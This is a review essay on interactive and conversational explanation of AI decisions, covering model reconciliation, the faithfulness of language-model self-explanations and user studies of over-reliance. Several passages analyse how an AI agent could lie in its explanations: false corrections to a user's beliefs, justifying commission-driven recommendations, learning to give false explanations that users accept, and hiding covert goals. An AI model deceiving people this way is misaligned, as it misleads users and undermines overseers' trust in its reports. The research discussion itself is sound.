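In model reconciliation, the agent corrects the listener's picture of how it decides, but it may make only changes that agree with its own model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), which introduced the method, points out that without this requirement an agent could generate explanations it knows are untrue.

The search can choose a false explanation because its goal is to make the agent's choice look best in the explainee's model, which is separate from telling the truth. Suppose Ada doesn't know about the limit on saturated fat or that steak has more than 5 g. She needs both facts to understand why the steak is missing. But she avoids shellfish and knows that the agent takes this into account, so the single false statement that the steak comes in oyster sauce would also be enough to explain its absence to her. A program that looks for the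 shortest explanation and isn't restricted to true statements would choose the oyster sauce.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, describe a similar case. A robot in a damaged building has to photograph a swimming pool, and its supervisor, Dave, has an outdated floor plan. Dave asks why the robot is taking such a long way round. The true explanation is that rubble blocks the way in two places, so it takes two corrections to Dave's model. The robot could instead make one false correction:

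- It could deny that there is a door between the engine room and the pool. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a lie of omission, because the robot denies part of its own model. This is worse than leaving out a true reason, since Dave ends up with a new false belief.
- It could claim that rubble blocks the door. They call this a lie of commission, because the robot makes something up.

Searching for lies takes more computation than searching for true explanations. If the agent's model and the explainee's differ in d points, there are 2ᵈ possible sets of true corrections. If the agent may change anything in either model, there are roughly 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ possible sets of changes, where m and n are the sizes of the two models. For example, if the models contain six and five statements and differ in three points, there are 8 sets of true corrections but about 2,000 possible sets of changes.

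This offers less protection than it seems to, because the program can stop at the first explanation that works. Suppose there are 20 true corrections and explaining the decision takes two of them. The program has to try all 20 individually and then up to 190 pairs. If it can also use false ones, it might have 100 single corrections to try, but if one of them works, it doesn't have to try any pairs.

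Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that someone has to program an agent to lie like this. Omission is the exception, because existing methods already leave things out when they look for the shortest explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues say one could call this a lie by omission, since the agent may be relying on the listener's false beliefs to keep its explanation short. They add that one could also call it a lie when an agent explains its decisions with a model it built afterwards and never used to make them. This would cover rules extracted from a neural network. Calling such rules a lie seems too harsh if the agent says they are an approximation, but fair if it presents them as its reasons.

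An agent that searches through explicit models has to be programmed to lie, but an agent that learns how to explain may learn to give false explanations without anyone intending it or writing a separate procedure for lying. If a developer rewards the agent whenever Ada accepts an explanation, it gets the same reward for a false explanation she accepts as for a true one.

In another version of the search, which Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the persuasion process, the decision can be bad. The agent starts with any decision and looks for a model in which that decision would be best, without consulting its own model. An agent that earned a commission on a brand of curry could use this process to justify recommending that brand to everybody.

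An agent can mislead even without giving an explanation. In another of their scenes, the robot climbs over the rubble, as Dave expects, so he has no reason to ask anything. But the robot secretly wants to spend the afternoon by the pool. Its behaviour matches his expectations for the wrong reasons, and no question about the route would reveal this.

### How people judge white lies

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked people what they thought of such explanations. Participants imagined searching a building for earthquake victims with a teammate. The teammate wanted to know why a route was roundabout. A truthful explanation would have to list every pile of rubble, but it would be quicker to say, falsely, that a certain door was blocked.

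The study had three versions. In one, 49 people imagined explaining the route to a human teammate. In another, 50 people judged a robot that explained it to a human. In the third, 48 people imagined explaining it to a robot.

Participants in all three groups tended to accept the white lie, and about 60% approved of it when the listener was a robot. But when they learned that the teammate would probably find out, approval disappeared in the two versions with a human listener and remained only in the one with a robot.

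The study also included a true but more abstract explanation, that the left and right parts of the building aren't connected in the upper part of the map. Participants knew that the explainer hadn't used this fact when planning the route. Even so, more than half of those with a human teammate approved of the explanation and only 15% opposed it. Approval was higher in the other two groups.

This suggests that people care more about whether an explanation is true than whether it describes how the explainer reasoned. But the agent's reasoning can matter to Ada. "The pasta is heavier than the curry" might be true, but if the agent never considered heaviness, she can't use this to predict what it will recommend next.

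The study is weak evidence that people would accept being lied to. The participants imagined telling the lie or watched a robot tell it to somebody else, so none of them was the person deceived. They were also told in the question that the false statement achieved its purpose "more effectively", which may have encouraged them to agree. In real life, they wouldn't know this beforehand.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an agent may have a faulty sensor or may have overlooked something, so its lie could have consequences it didn't foresee. They think people may judge the agent more harshly for this than for an honest mistake. Even if the agent is right about everything else, the lie can cause trouble. Ada, who believes the problem was oyster sauce, might buy a plain steak the next day. If she had learned about the fat limit, she would have known not to.

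Doctors have debated this longer than computer scientists have. An ancient Greek medical text advises them to conceal most things from their patients, but Chakraborti and Kambhampati report that support for such deception has fallen among both doctors and patients. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, an earlier version of the paper, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) also note that placebos work only while patients trust their doctors, and that this trust is likely to erode as deception becomes common knowledge. Ada's trust in an agent she consults every evening would probably erode too, since discovering one lie would give her reason to doubt all its other explanations.

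### Language models that teach people about themselves

Language models can adapt an explanation far more freely than the agents in these examples. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using this ability to help people understand the models themselves. In their approach, which they call agentic interpretability, a language model talks with a user, gradually works out what she knows, and uses that to help her understand the model better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers study a model's internal workings.

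They argue that information about the user makes explanations more efficient, since a model without it has to guess what she needs or explain everything at length. They also argue that it lets the model offer clarifications before she asks for them, which the thirteen-message protocol doesn't allow.

People also risk falling behind AI systems that have learned things people don't know. Researchers have already found concepts in AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that could talk with a player, find out which ideas the player had nearly mastered, set puzzles at that level, and answer questions.

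They concede that this approach may sacrifice completeness, because a conversation covers only what comes up in it and a deceptive model could steer it away from important behaviour. They think inspective methods may work better for high-stakes uses, such as checking a model for hidden goals. They also warn that a model's picture of the user may affect its behaviour in subtle, undesired ways.

This last warning deserves more attention. To teach Ada well, a model needs to know what she believes and which reasons she finds convincing. A model optimizing for her approval would need the same information to choose a false reason that she would accept.

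Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its behavior. Kim and colleagues write that "models do not know why they behave as they do", and compare them to native speakers who form correct sentences but can't state the rules of grammar. They hope that a person and a model could work out the reasons together, as a friend might help you notice your own habits by asking about hypothetical situations.

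So a language model's false explanation isn't necessarily a lie. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts an incorrect answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one. Ada might be able to bring out the model's real reasons with the right question if the model knows them, but if it doesn't, more questions will only get her more guesses.

Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could talk to a model while changing its internal workings, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. For example, they might suppress the units that respond to saturated fat and ask the model what has changed. Since the researchers know what they did, they can check the answer without relying on the model's honesty or self-knowledge. This is a good idea, but Kim and colleagues report no experiment, and Ada couldn't run the check herself.

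### Do their explanations give the real reasons?

A plausible explanation may not be faithful to how a model reached its output. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so all tests of faithfulness are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rely on different assumptions and may measure different things, and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

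The most encouraging recent result comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which language models tried to predict another model's behaviour with and without its explanation. If the explanation contains real information about how the model decides, it should improve the predictions.

The predictions became more accurate with explanations for every model in the study, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the models with the best results, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. For example, if predictions were right in 70 of 100 cases without explanations and in 80 with them, accuracy would rise by ten points and errors would fall by a third, from 30 to 20.

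The result held when the researchers used different models to make the predictions, worded the prompts differently, or replaced the explanations written for users with the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Weak models gave less faithful explanations, but above a modest level of ability, larger models weren't consistently better. More reasoning before the answer also helped little. It is therefore risky to assume that newer models will solve the problem just by being more capable.

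This is good evidence that the explanations carry information, but weaker evidence that they identify what produced the answer. An explanation, like a set of extracted rules, can predict verdicts well and still give the wrong cause. Even with the best explanations, about two thirds of the wrong predictions remained wrong.

Other work gives more reason to doubt models' explanations of themselves. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that features added to a prompt can bias a model's written reasoning, so this reasoning isn't always what causes the answer. Its own experiment tested models' reports about their current state, such as "I'm uncertain", by changing the framing of the situation while keeping the model's functional state the same. The reports changed with the framing, so they can't have been simple readings of that state.

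The experiment varied the framing rather than a user's beliefs, so it provides only indirect evidence about whether a model would bend its explanation towards what Ada believes. For a direct test, researchers could give a model the same list of dishes many times, mentioning in half of the runs that the user worries about prices and in the other half that she worries about the climate. If the model recommended the curry equally often in both halves but gave reasons that matched the user's worries, it would be fitting its reasons to the listener.

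They would need many runs because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this is one reason existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models that explain themselves. Suppose a model recommends the curry in eight runs out of ten. If somebody deletes the figure for saturated fat and the model then recommends steak, the deletion could have caused the change, or this could be one of the two runs in ten in which the model wouldn't have recommended the curry anyway.

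The paper also cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. If Ada asks for reasons along with a recommendation, she may therefore get a different dish than if she had asked for the recommendation alone.

### Letting the language model only translate

These problems arise because the same language model makes a decision and accounts for it. A developer can avoid this by letting something else decide, and using the language model only to work out what the user is asking. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system of this kind for predictors that work with tables of data. For Ada's agent, it would go like this:

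1. Ada types, "Would you recommend the steak if I cut its saturated fat by 10 g?"
2. A language model translates this into a formal query: select the steak, decrease saturated fat by 10, and predict the verdict.
3. An ordinary program runs the query. The steak now has 4 g of saturated fat and still has 40 g of protein, so it passes.
4. The program puts the result into a prepared sentence: "With saturated fat decreased by 10 g, I would recommend the steak."

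People can also use the queries to ask for the most important features, the smallest change that would reverse a verdict, or the kinds of cases that the predictor gets wrong. They can ask follow-ups such as "What about the pasta?" because a query can refer to earlier ones. Slack and colleagues found that the query language could express 30 of 31 typical questions about AI systems.

In this design, the language model never writes the answer, so it cannot invent a reason. Errors can still enter at every step.

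**The translation can be wrong.** If the language model reads "by 10 g" as "to 10 g", the steak is still over the limit and the verdict flips. Slack and colleagues measured how often the translation exactly matched the correct query. Their best language model achieved the following percentages:

| Data | Forms of query seen in training | New forms of query | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 74.6 | 44.6 | 63.5 |
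| Reoffending | 76.9 | 24.1 | 66.4 |
| Diabetes | 84.4 | 51.2 | 76.8 |

An exact match is a strict standard, since two different queries can produce the same answer. When 58 people used the system to answer set questions, it failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 inputs. But misreading a question is more dangerous than failing to resolve it. The system allows only valid queries, so a wrong translation usually still runs and produces a confident, correct answer to a different question. A current language model would probably translate much better than the ones from 2022, but it could still misread an ambiguous question.

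The prepared sentences offer some protection because they state how the system understood the question. If Ada reads "With saturated fat set to 10 g", she can see that the system misunderstood her.

**The answer can be an approximation.** If Ada asks which features mattered most, the program has to estimate the answer, whereas if she asks what would happen to a different steak, it can run the predictor and report the output. TalkToModel compares several estimates of which features mattered and picks the one that scores highest on a test of faithfulness. The test makes small random changes to the features that an estimate ranks highest and measures how much the predictor's output changes.

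Suppose that a network scores dishes by protein, saturated fat, salt and fibre. One estimate ranks fat first and salt second, and another ranks protein first and fat second. The system first changes only the top feature in each ranking, then the top two together, and adds up the average effects:

| Ranking | Effect of changing the top feature | Effect of changing the top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
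| Fat, salt | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Protein, fat | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

It would therefore show Ada the first ranking. This is better than picking an estimate at random, but the best of a few estimates may still be poor. The test also covers only small changes. If the network behaves almost like R2, a steak with 14 g of saturated fat is so far over the limit that a small change in fat hardly affects its score. Fat would then look unimportant, although it is the reason for the rejection.

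**The wording can add a false claim.** Slack and colleagues used prepared sentences to keep the system from making things up. They suggest that a language model could in future write the answers from the query results. This would make it easier to adapt the answer to Ada, but would bring back some of the risk. For example, "The steak has 14 g of saturated fat and the limit is 5 g, so red meat is out" gets both figures right, so a program that checked only the figures would accept it. The conclusion is still false, because a lean cut could meet the limit.

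**There may be no query that matches the person's question.** If Ada asks why saturated fat matters, R1 to R3 don't contain the answer. The closest query might be about how important fat is to the agent's decisions, which isn't what she wants to know. The language model could answer from its general knowledge of nutrition, but the agent should then say that this part doesn't come from its rules.

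The design suits Ada's agent because R1 to R3 make the decision, so most questions about it can be answered exactly from those rules. It doesn't help if a language model chose the curry itself. The program could still run that model on other dishes and report what it recommends, which would be more reliable than asking the model for its reasons. But the program would have no rules to consult about why the model chose the curry, and any reason the model gave would need the same testing as before.

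## Whether interactive explanation improves human understanding

A true answer doesn't help someone who misreads it or draws the wrong conclusion from it, so researchers have to test whether people understand more after a dialogue than after a fixed explanation. They have run a fair number of such experiments, but the results are hard to compare because the experiments measure different things.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

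Suppose Ada judges ten dishes for herself, sees the agent's verdicts and explanations, and then judges the dishes again. Researchers could measure:

- **Satisfaction:** how much she likes the explanations. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants rated statements such as "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations" on a seven-point scale.
- **Trust:** whether she believes that the agent is competent, reliable and predictable. Researchers usually measure this with a questionnaire too.
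- **Acceptance:** how often she ends up with the agent's verdict.
- **Correct reliance:** whether she follows the agent when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.
- **Comprehension:** whether she can predict the agent's verdict on a new dish, or use what she has learned on a different problem (transfer). In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), people predicted a model's outputs before and after a dialogue, so the researchers could see how much they had learned.

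Acceptance and correct reliance can move in opposite directions. Suppose the agent is right about seven of the ten dishes. At first Ada agrees with it on five, of which four are right. Of the other five, the agent is right about three and Ada about two. If she now adopts all of the agent's verdicts, her acceptance rises from 50% to 100%, and she gets seven dishes right instead of six. But she also over-relies on the agent, because she abandons both of the correct judgements that could have protected her from its mistakes. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to count separately how often people switch when the agent is right (3/3 for Ada) and how often they hold firm when it is wrong (0/2).

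Relying on an agent correctly is still different from understanding it. A dietitian might correctly overrule the agent because she knows about food, without any idea how it decides.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises their work, people feel confident that they know how a bicycle or a zip works, but lose that confidence when asked for the details.

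The same paper describes a case with AI, in which Chromik and colleagues gave people explanations of a model's decisions. Afterwards people felt that they understood the model, but they did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. This could easily happen to Ada. Once she has heard that the steak has 14 g of saturated fat and the limit is 5 g, she may feel she knows how the agent chooses. If she then sees a green salad with hardly any fat, she may predict that the agent will recommend it, but the agent rejects it because it has only 4 g of protein.

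People's feeling of understanding is sometimes accurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people's ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand matched how well they had understood what it stated. But Ada understood everything the agent stated about the steak, and her mistake about the salad came from something it left out. The interviewees' mistakes in the credit-card study also came from omissions. People may be able to tell fairly well whether they followed a sentence, but not whether they know how the whole system works.

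According to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people also consistently report that counterfactual explanations, which say what would have changed a decision, help them understand, but several studies found no improvement in objective tests. In the paper's own experiment, explanations that named a single alternative value ("I would have recommended the steak at 4 g of saturated fat") did not significantly improve understanding compared with no explanation, but those that gave a range ("at anything up to 5 g") did. This fits the case for rules, since Ada can apply a range to the next cut of meat. However, the researchers found that although explanations helped people decide when they came with the AI's prediction, less of that help carried over.

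### How many systems anyone has tested

Mindlin, Beer and colleagues searched three databases in February 2023 for systems that explain AI through dialogue, for their review *Beyond one-shot explanations* (2025). They kept 15 papers from an initial 1,339 records, and describe results from human participants for only six of those papers.

Five of the six studies relied on questionnaires, interviews or records of what people did. One group analysed 621 dialogues to see what users ask about a model, and another found that 32 of 35 participants asked for an explanation when they could. Neither finding shows that anybody understood more. Only Sklar and Azhar, in 2018, gave people a task with an objective score, a treasure hunt with a robot that could explain its decisions. The explanations did not significantly improve performance, and fewer than a third of the participants felt they needed to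 ask for an explanation.

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* has a wider scope, covering 48 studies in which people tried interactive explanations, including ones without a conversation. It too describes the evidence of benefits as unclear.

### The nutrition-coach experiment

The Expectation partners' experiment also relied mostly on questionnaires. In *Towards interactive explanation-based nutrition virtual coaching systems*, Buzcu, Tessa and colleagues (2024) had 54 people use two versions of the nutrition adviser, with a three-minute break in between. Half started with each version. The plain version recommended a recipe, and the user could accept it or ask for another. The interactive version added explanations and let the user criticise the recipe, the explanation or both. Both chose from the same set of about 1,300 recipes by the same method.

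The agent scored each recipe on its nutrients, its calories and how well it suited the user, and picked the one with the highest score. It produced the explanation afterwards. It fitted a decision tree to recipes labelled as suitable or unsuitable, found the three features that mattered most in the tree, and wrote a short sentence praising each. It could also compare the recipe with a similar one that had scored lower.

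| | Plain version | Interactive version | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that ended without agreement | 2 | 1 | – |
| Average rounds to agreement | 3.6 | 3.1 | p = 0.347 |
| Accepted a highly healthy recipe | 25 people | 19 people | p = 0.40 for all three levels of healthiness |
| Accepted a healthy recipe | 22 people | 29 people | |
| Accepted an unhealthy recipe | 7 people | 6 people | |

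(The healthiness figures add up to 54 in both columns, although three sessions ended without agreement.)

Neither the number of rounds nor healthiness differed significantly between the two versions. Eighteen people needed more rounds with the interactive version, 22 with the plain one, and 14 needed the same number with both. According to the abstract, however, the interactive system was more effective "regarding the number of agreements and rounds", although the number of agreements differed by only one session.

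Even a clear drop in rounds would have been hard to interpret. People might accept a recipe sooner because they understand why it suits them, or because three sentences of praise have persuaded them.

In the questionnaires, people rated the interactive version significantly higher on two questions about how sociable it was (p = 0.002 and 0.001) and on whether it gave them the information they needed to make an informed choice (p = 0.0009). Ratings did not differ significantly on three questions about usability (p = 0.87, 0.84 and 0.91) or on acceptability (p = 0.5). When asked which version they preferred, 45 people chose the interactive one, which gave explanations and let them answer back, 3 chose the plain one and 6 had no preference.

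However, at most 12 of the 54 participants used the chance to criticise an explanation. Four said that an explanation didn't fit their case, four that it wasn't convincing, two that it wasn't clear enough, and one that it was incomplete, while one disagreed with it. The others may have been content, and two or three used the free-text option to leave a positive comment. But most participants never saw an explanation revised at their request, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations that develop in response to the listener.

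Buzcu and colleagues counted agreements, rounds and healthy choices and looked at the feedback, but they didn't ask anyone to predict what the coach would recommend next, so their results don't show whether the explanations improved comprehension. The project's own report had described an exam-like comprehension test, which would have been useful here.

The design also can't show whether people preferred the interactive version for its explanations or for the chance to give feedback, because the two came together. Buzcu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that separating the effects would require a system that accepts criticism without responding with a better explanation, which nobody would want to use. This defence isn't convincing, because a system would still be useful if a user said "I don't like courgettes" and it offered another recipe without explaining it. A system that explained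 its recipes but took no criticism would be useful too. Adding these two versions would have separated the effects.

### The same explanations on a dashboard and in a chat

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) came much closer to testing conversation on its own. Its 306 participants judged whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw the prediction of a model that was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision.

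One group got no explanations. The other four could use the same five explanation methods, such as importance scores, the smallest change that would reverse the verdict, and a tool for trying out different applicants, but each group had a different interface. One had a dashboard with tabs. Another had a chat in which people picked questions from buttons. A third had the same chat, but it also steered people towards the three features they had relied on in their own first decision. The last group could type anything to a chat agent that ran on GPT-4.

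| Interface | Average time in minutes | Correct final decisions | Final decisions that matched the model's | Switched to the model's verdict when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own verdict when it was right and the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 22 | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 52 | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
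| Chat that checks the user's own reasons | 45 | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 62 | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

People accepted the model's verdicts significantly more often with any of the explanation interfaces, but their final decisions were not significantly better. With every interface, they gave up correct judgements more readily than wrong ones. They kept a correct judgement 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard, and 11% with GPT-4, which was significantly lower than with the dashboard as well. Every group made fewer correct decisions than the model would have made alone.

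He and colleagues found no significant differences in understanding between the dashboard and the two chats with buttons, and write that they "did not find any support" for their hypothesis that the conversational interface would do better. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three on the objective measure. Despite these results, the researchers state in the abstract that the conversational interface can give users a better understanding than the dashboard.

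However, that measure is flawed because it compared the three features people said had influenced their own decisions with the features that mattered most to the model. Someone who knew exactly how the model worked but disagreed with it would have scored badly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about reliance but weaker evidence about comprehension.

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth. Some of their results support this. People who could use the dashboard or a chat with buttons found the model more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but they got worse at resisting its mistakes. Those who rated their own understanding higher also over-relied more. The experiment didn't test the illusion directly, which the researchers could have done by asking people to describe how the model decides and checking whether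 their confidence dropped.

The dashboard caused much of the over-reliance without any conversation, so dialogue can't be the main cause. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, with over 1,500 participants, which also found that explaining individual recommendations made people more likely to accept them, even when the recommendations were wrong. The GPT-4 result needs more caution because the researchers added that group after registering their plan, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer model would probably describe the explanations more accurately, but it would probably also sound more convincing, which could make over-reliance worse.

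### Language models as teachers

A language model might explain better if told to keep checking what the listener understands. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*. They had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 explain the board game Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle to people for up to 15 minutes. In one setting, they told the model only to act as an explainer. In the other, they also told it to find gaps in the listener's knowledge and adapt its explanations to them. After filtering, they had results from 277 people.

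| Measure | Plain instructions | Instructions to monitor and adapt |
|---|---|---|
| How well people thought they understood the topic, before and after (out of 5) | 2.4 → 3.7 | 2.5 → 3.8 |
| How far they felt the model worked with them (out of 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Correct answers to 14 questions of knowledge | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers to 5 questions about what to do | 67.0% | 69.5% |

With the instructions, the model tested people's prior knowledge more often and gave shorter answers, while people wrote more messages and did more of the explaining themselves. People also noticed the difference, since the rise from 3.7 to 4.1 is significant, but they didn't learn significantly more.

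Fichtel and colleagues point out that more people did very well with the adaptive instructions, and more did badly. They take this as a sign that the approach helps some people in a way that doesn't show in the average. That is possible, but by the same reasoning it would harm others, and the scores were only slightly more spread out (standard deviation of 16.6 points, compared with 15.6).

A simpler explanation is that the model didn't adapt very well. In the 14 dialogues where people signalled that they hadn't understood, its next explanations became somewhat easier to read for sleep and black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto. So the experiment shows only that telling this model to adapt didn't help, and that people gave it credit for trying. Adapting well might still help. We also can't tell how much anyone learned from talking to the model, because the researchers tested knowledge only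 after the conversation and had no group that read a text instead.

*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversation helps people understand explanations of image-recognition models, such as heat maps. Of the 60 participants, twenty discussed the explanations with a language model the researchers had trained for this purpose, twenty talked to the same model without that training, and twenty read about the explanations on their own. The researchers tested participants' understanding before and after, and had them pick the best of several models using only the explanations. They report that the group with the trained model improved much more than either of the other groups.

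This is the most encouraging result of recent years, and it uses an objective test. It is evidence for letting people ask questions, rather than for keeping a model of the explainee, because the readers had nobody to ask. It also suggests that being able to ask isn't enough, since the untrained model answered questions too, but independent annotators judged its answers less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study, *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), in which people understood such explanations significantly better after a human expert had answered their questions. The newer experiment had only twenty people in each group, so somebody should repeat it before relying on the size of the effect.

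### A chat against a list of answers

People who read an explanation may do worse than people who get it through a chat simply because the chat covers things the text leaves out. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* by giving one group a chat assistant based on a language model and the other a written list of questions and answers on the topics the assistant was meant to cover.

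Participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. They could see a model's predictions and curves showing how it used each feature, such as temperature or wind speed. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. In the learning phase, participants worked through 16 cases with help and feedback, and the model was badly wrong about half of them. The researchers then tested participants on new cases without the help, and asked them how the model behaved and where it went wrong.

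This is a good test of comprehension, because people had to use what they remembered. Participants' predictions were off by 99 bikes on average, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered about 48% of the questions about the model's behaviour (20% by chance) and about 33% of those about its errors (17% by chance). But the group with the chat did no better than the group with the list.

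The results are preliminary and come from only 42 people, who made modest use of the help. With 21 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be very large for a change of format. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of conversation. We also can't tell whether the chat or the list contributed anything, because everyone had one form of help or the other, along with feedback and common sense about cycling.

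### An experiment that would isolate adaptation

None of these comparisons shows whether it helps to choose each piece of an explanation to suit the listener. A chat differs from a dashboard or a text in many ways. The adaptive versions of SNAPE-PM also took more turns than the fixed one, and the explanations in the sorting and nuclear-plant experiments didn't adapt to the listener.

Psychologists have a standard way to deal with this, called a yoked control, in which one participant's record determines what another participant gets. For Ada's agent it could work like this:

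1. Researchers write 20 short pieces about how the agent decides, such as the fat limit, the reason for it, and the rule about avoided foods. Everyone will read eight of them, one at a time, and mark each as clear or unclear.
2. They pair people at random. In one pair, Ada gets pieces that an explainee model chooses from her responses. Ben gets Ada's eight pieces in Ada's order, whatever he responds.
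3. Both then predict the agent's verdicts on new dishes without help. To test transfer, they also predict its verdicts for a user with a different fat limit. They take a similar test a week later.
4. Both rate how satisfied they are and how well they think they understand the agent.

Ada and Ben read the same pieces in the same number of turns, and both respond after each one. If people in Ada's position do better on average, the reason must be that the explainer chose the pieces for them. Suppose Ben already knows why saturated fat matters but has never heard of the rule about avoided foods. If Ada's record includes three pieces on cholesterol and none on that rule, he wastes three turns and gets some of the test wrong. If he still does as well as Ada, the explainee model has not helped.

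Ben must not be able to type questions. If he asked about pork and got a sentence about cholesterol, he would feel ignored, and the experiment would partly measure his annoyance. But this restriction removes the questions that seem to have helped in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so a separate experiment is needed to test whether answering questions helps.

A better result for Ada's group than for Ben's wouldn't show that adaptive explanations are better than good fixed ones, because Ben's explanation was made for somebody else and may be worse than one a good writer would produce for everybody. A third group should get eight pieces in a fixed order that worked well in a pilot study. If Ada's group does better than Ben's but not better than the third group, then a badly matched explanation does harm, but a decent fixed explanation works as well as an adaptive one and takes much less work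 to build.

The researchers should also record which piece the explainee model would have chosen for Ben at each turn. If it would have picked the same one seven times out of eight, the two explanations hardly differed for him and the experiment can't tell us much. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) suggests this is a real risk. A language model wrote explanations for experts and non-experts, and in the study on construction, people recognised the intended kind of reader only about half the time. That is better than chance, but it suggests that explanations written for different readers can still read much alike.

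The satisfaction ratings matter because they could fall even as understanding improves. *Less or More* (2025) found that people preferred explanations that were always there to ones that appeared only when a system determined they were needed. Ada might learn more from an adaptive explanation and still prefer to see everything.

The experiment would need about 175 people in each group, or 525 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations. That is a lot more than 42, but online studies of this size are common enough, and the agent could be as simple as R1 to R3.
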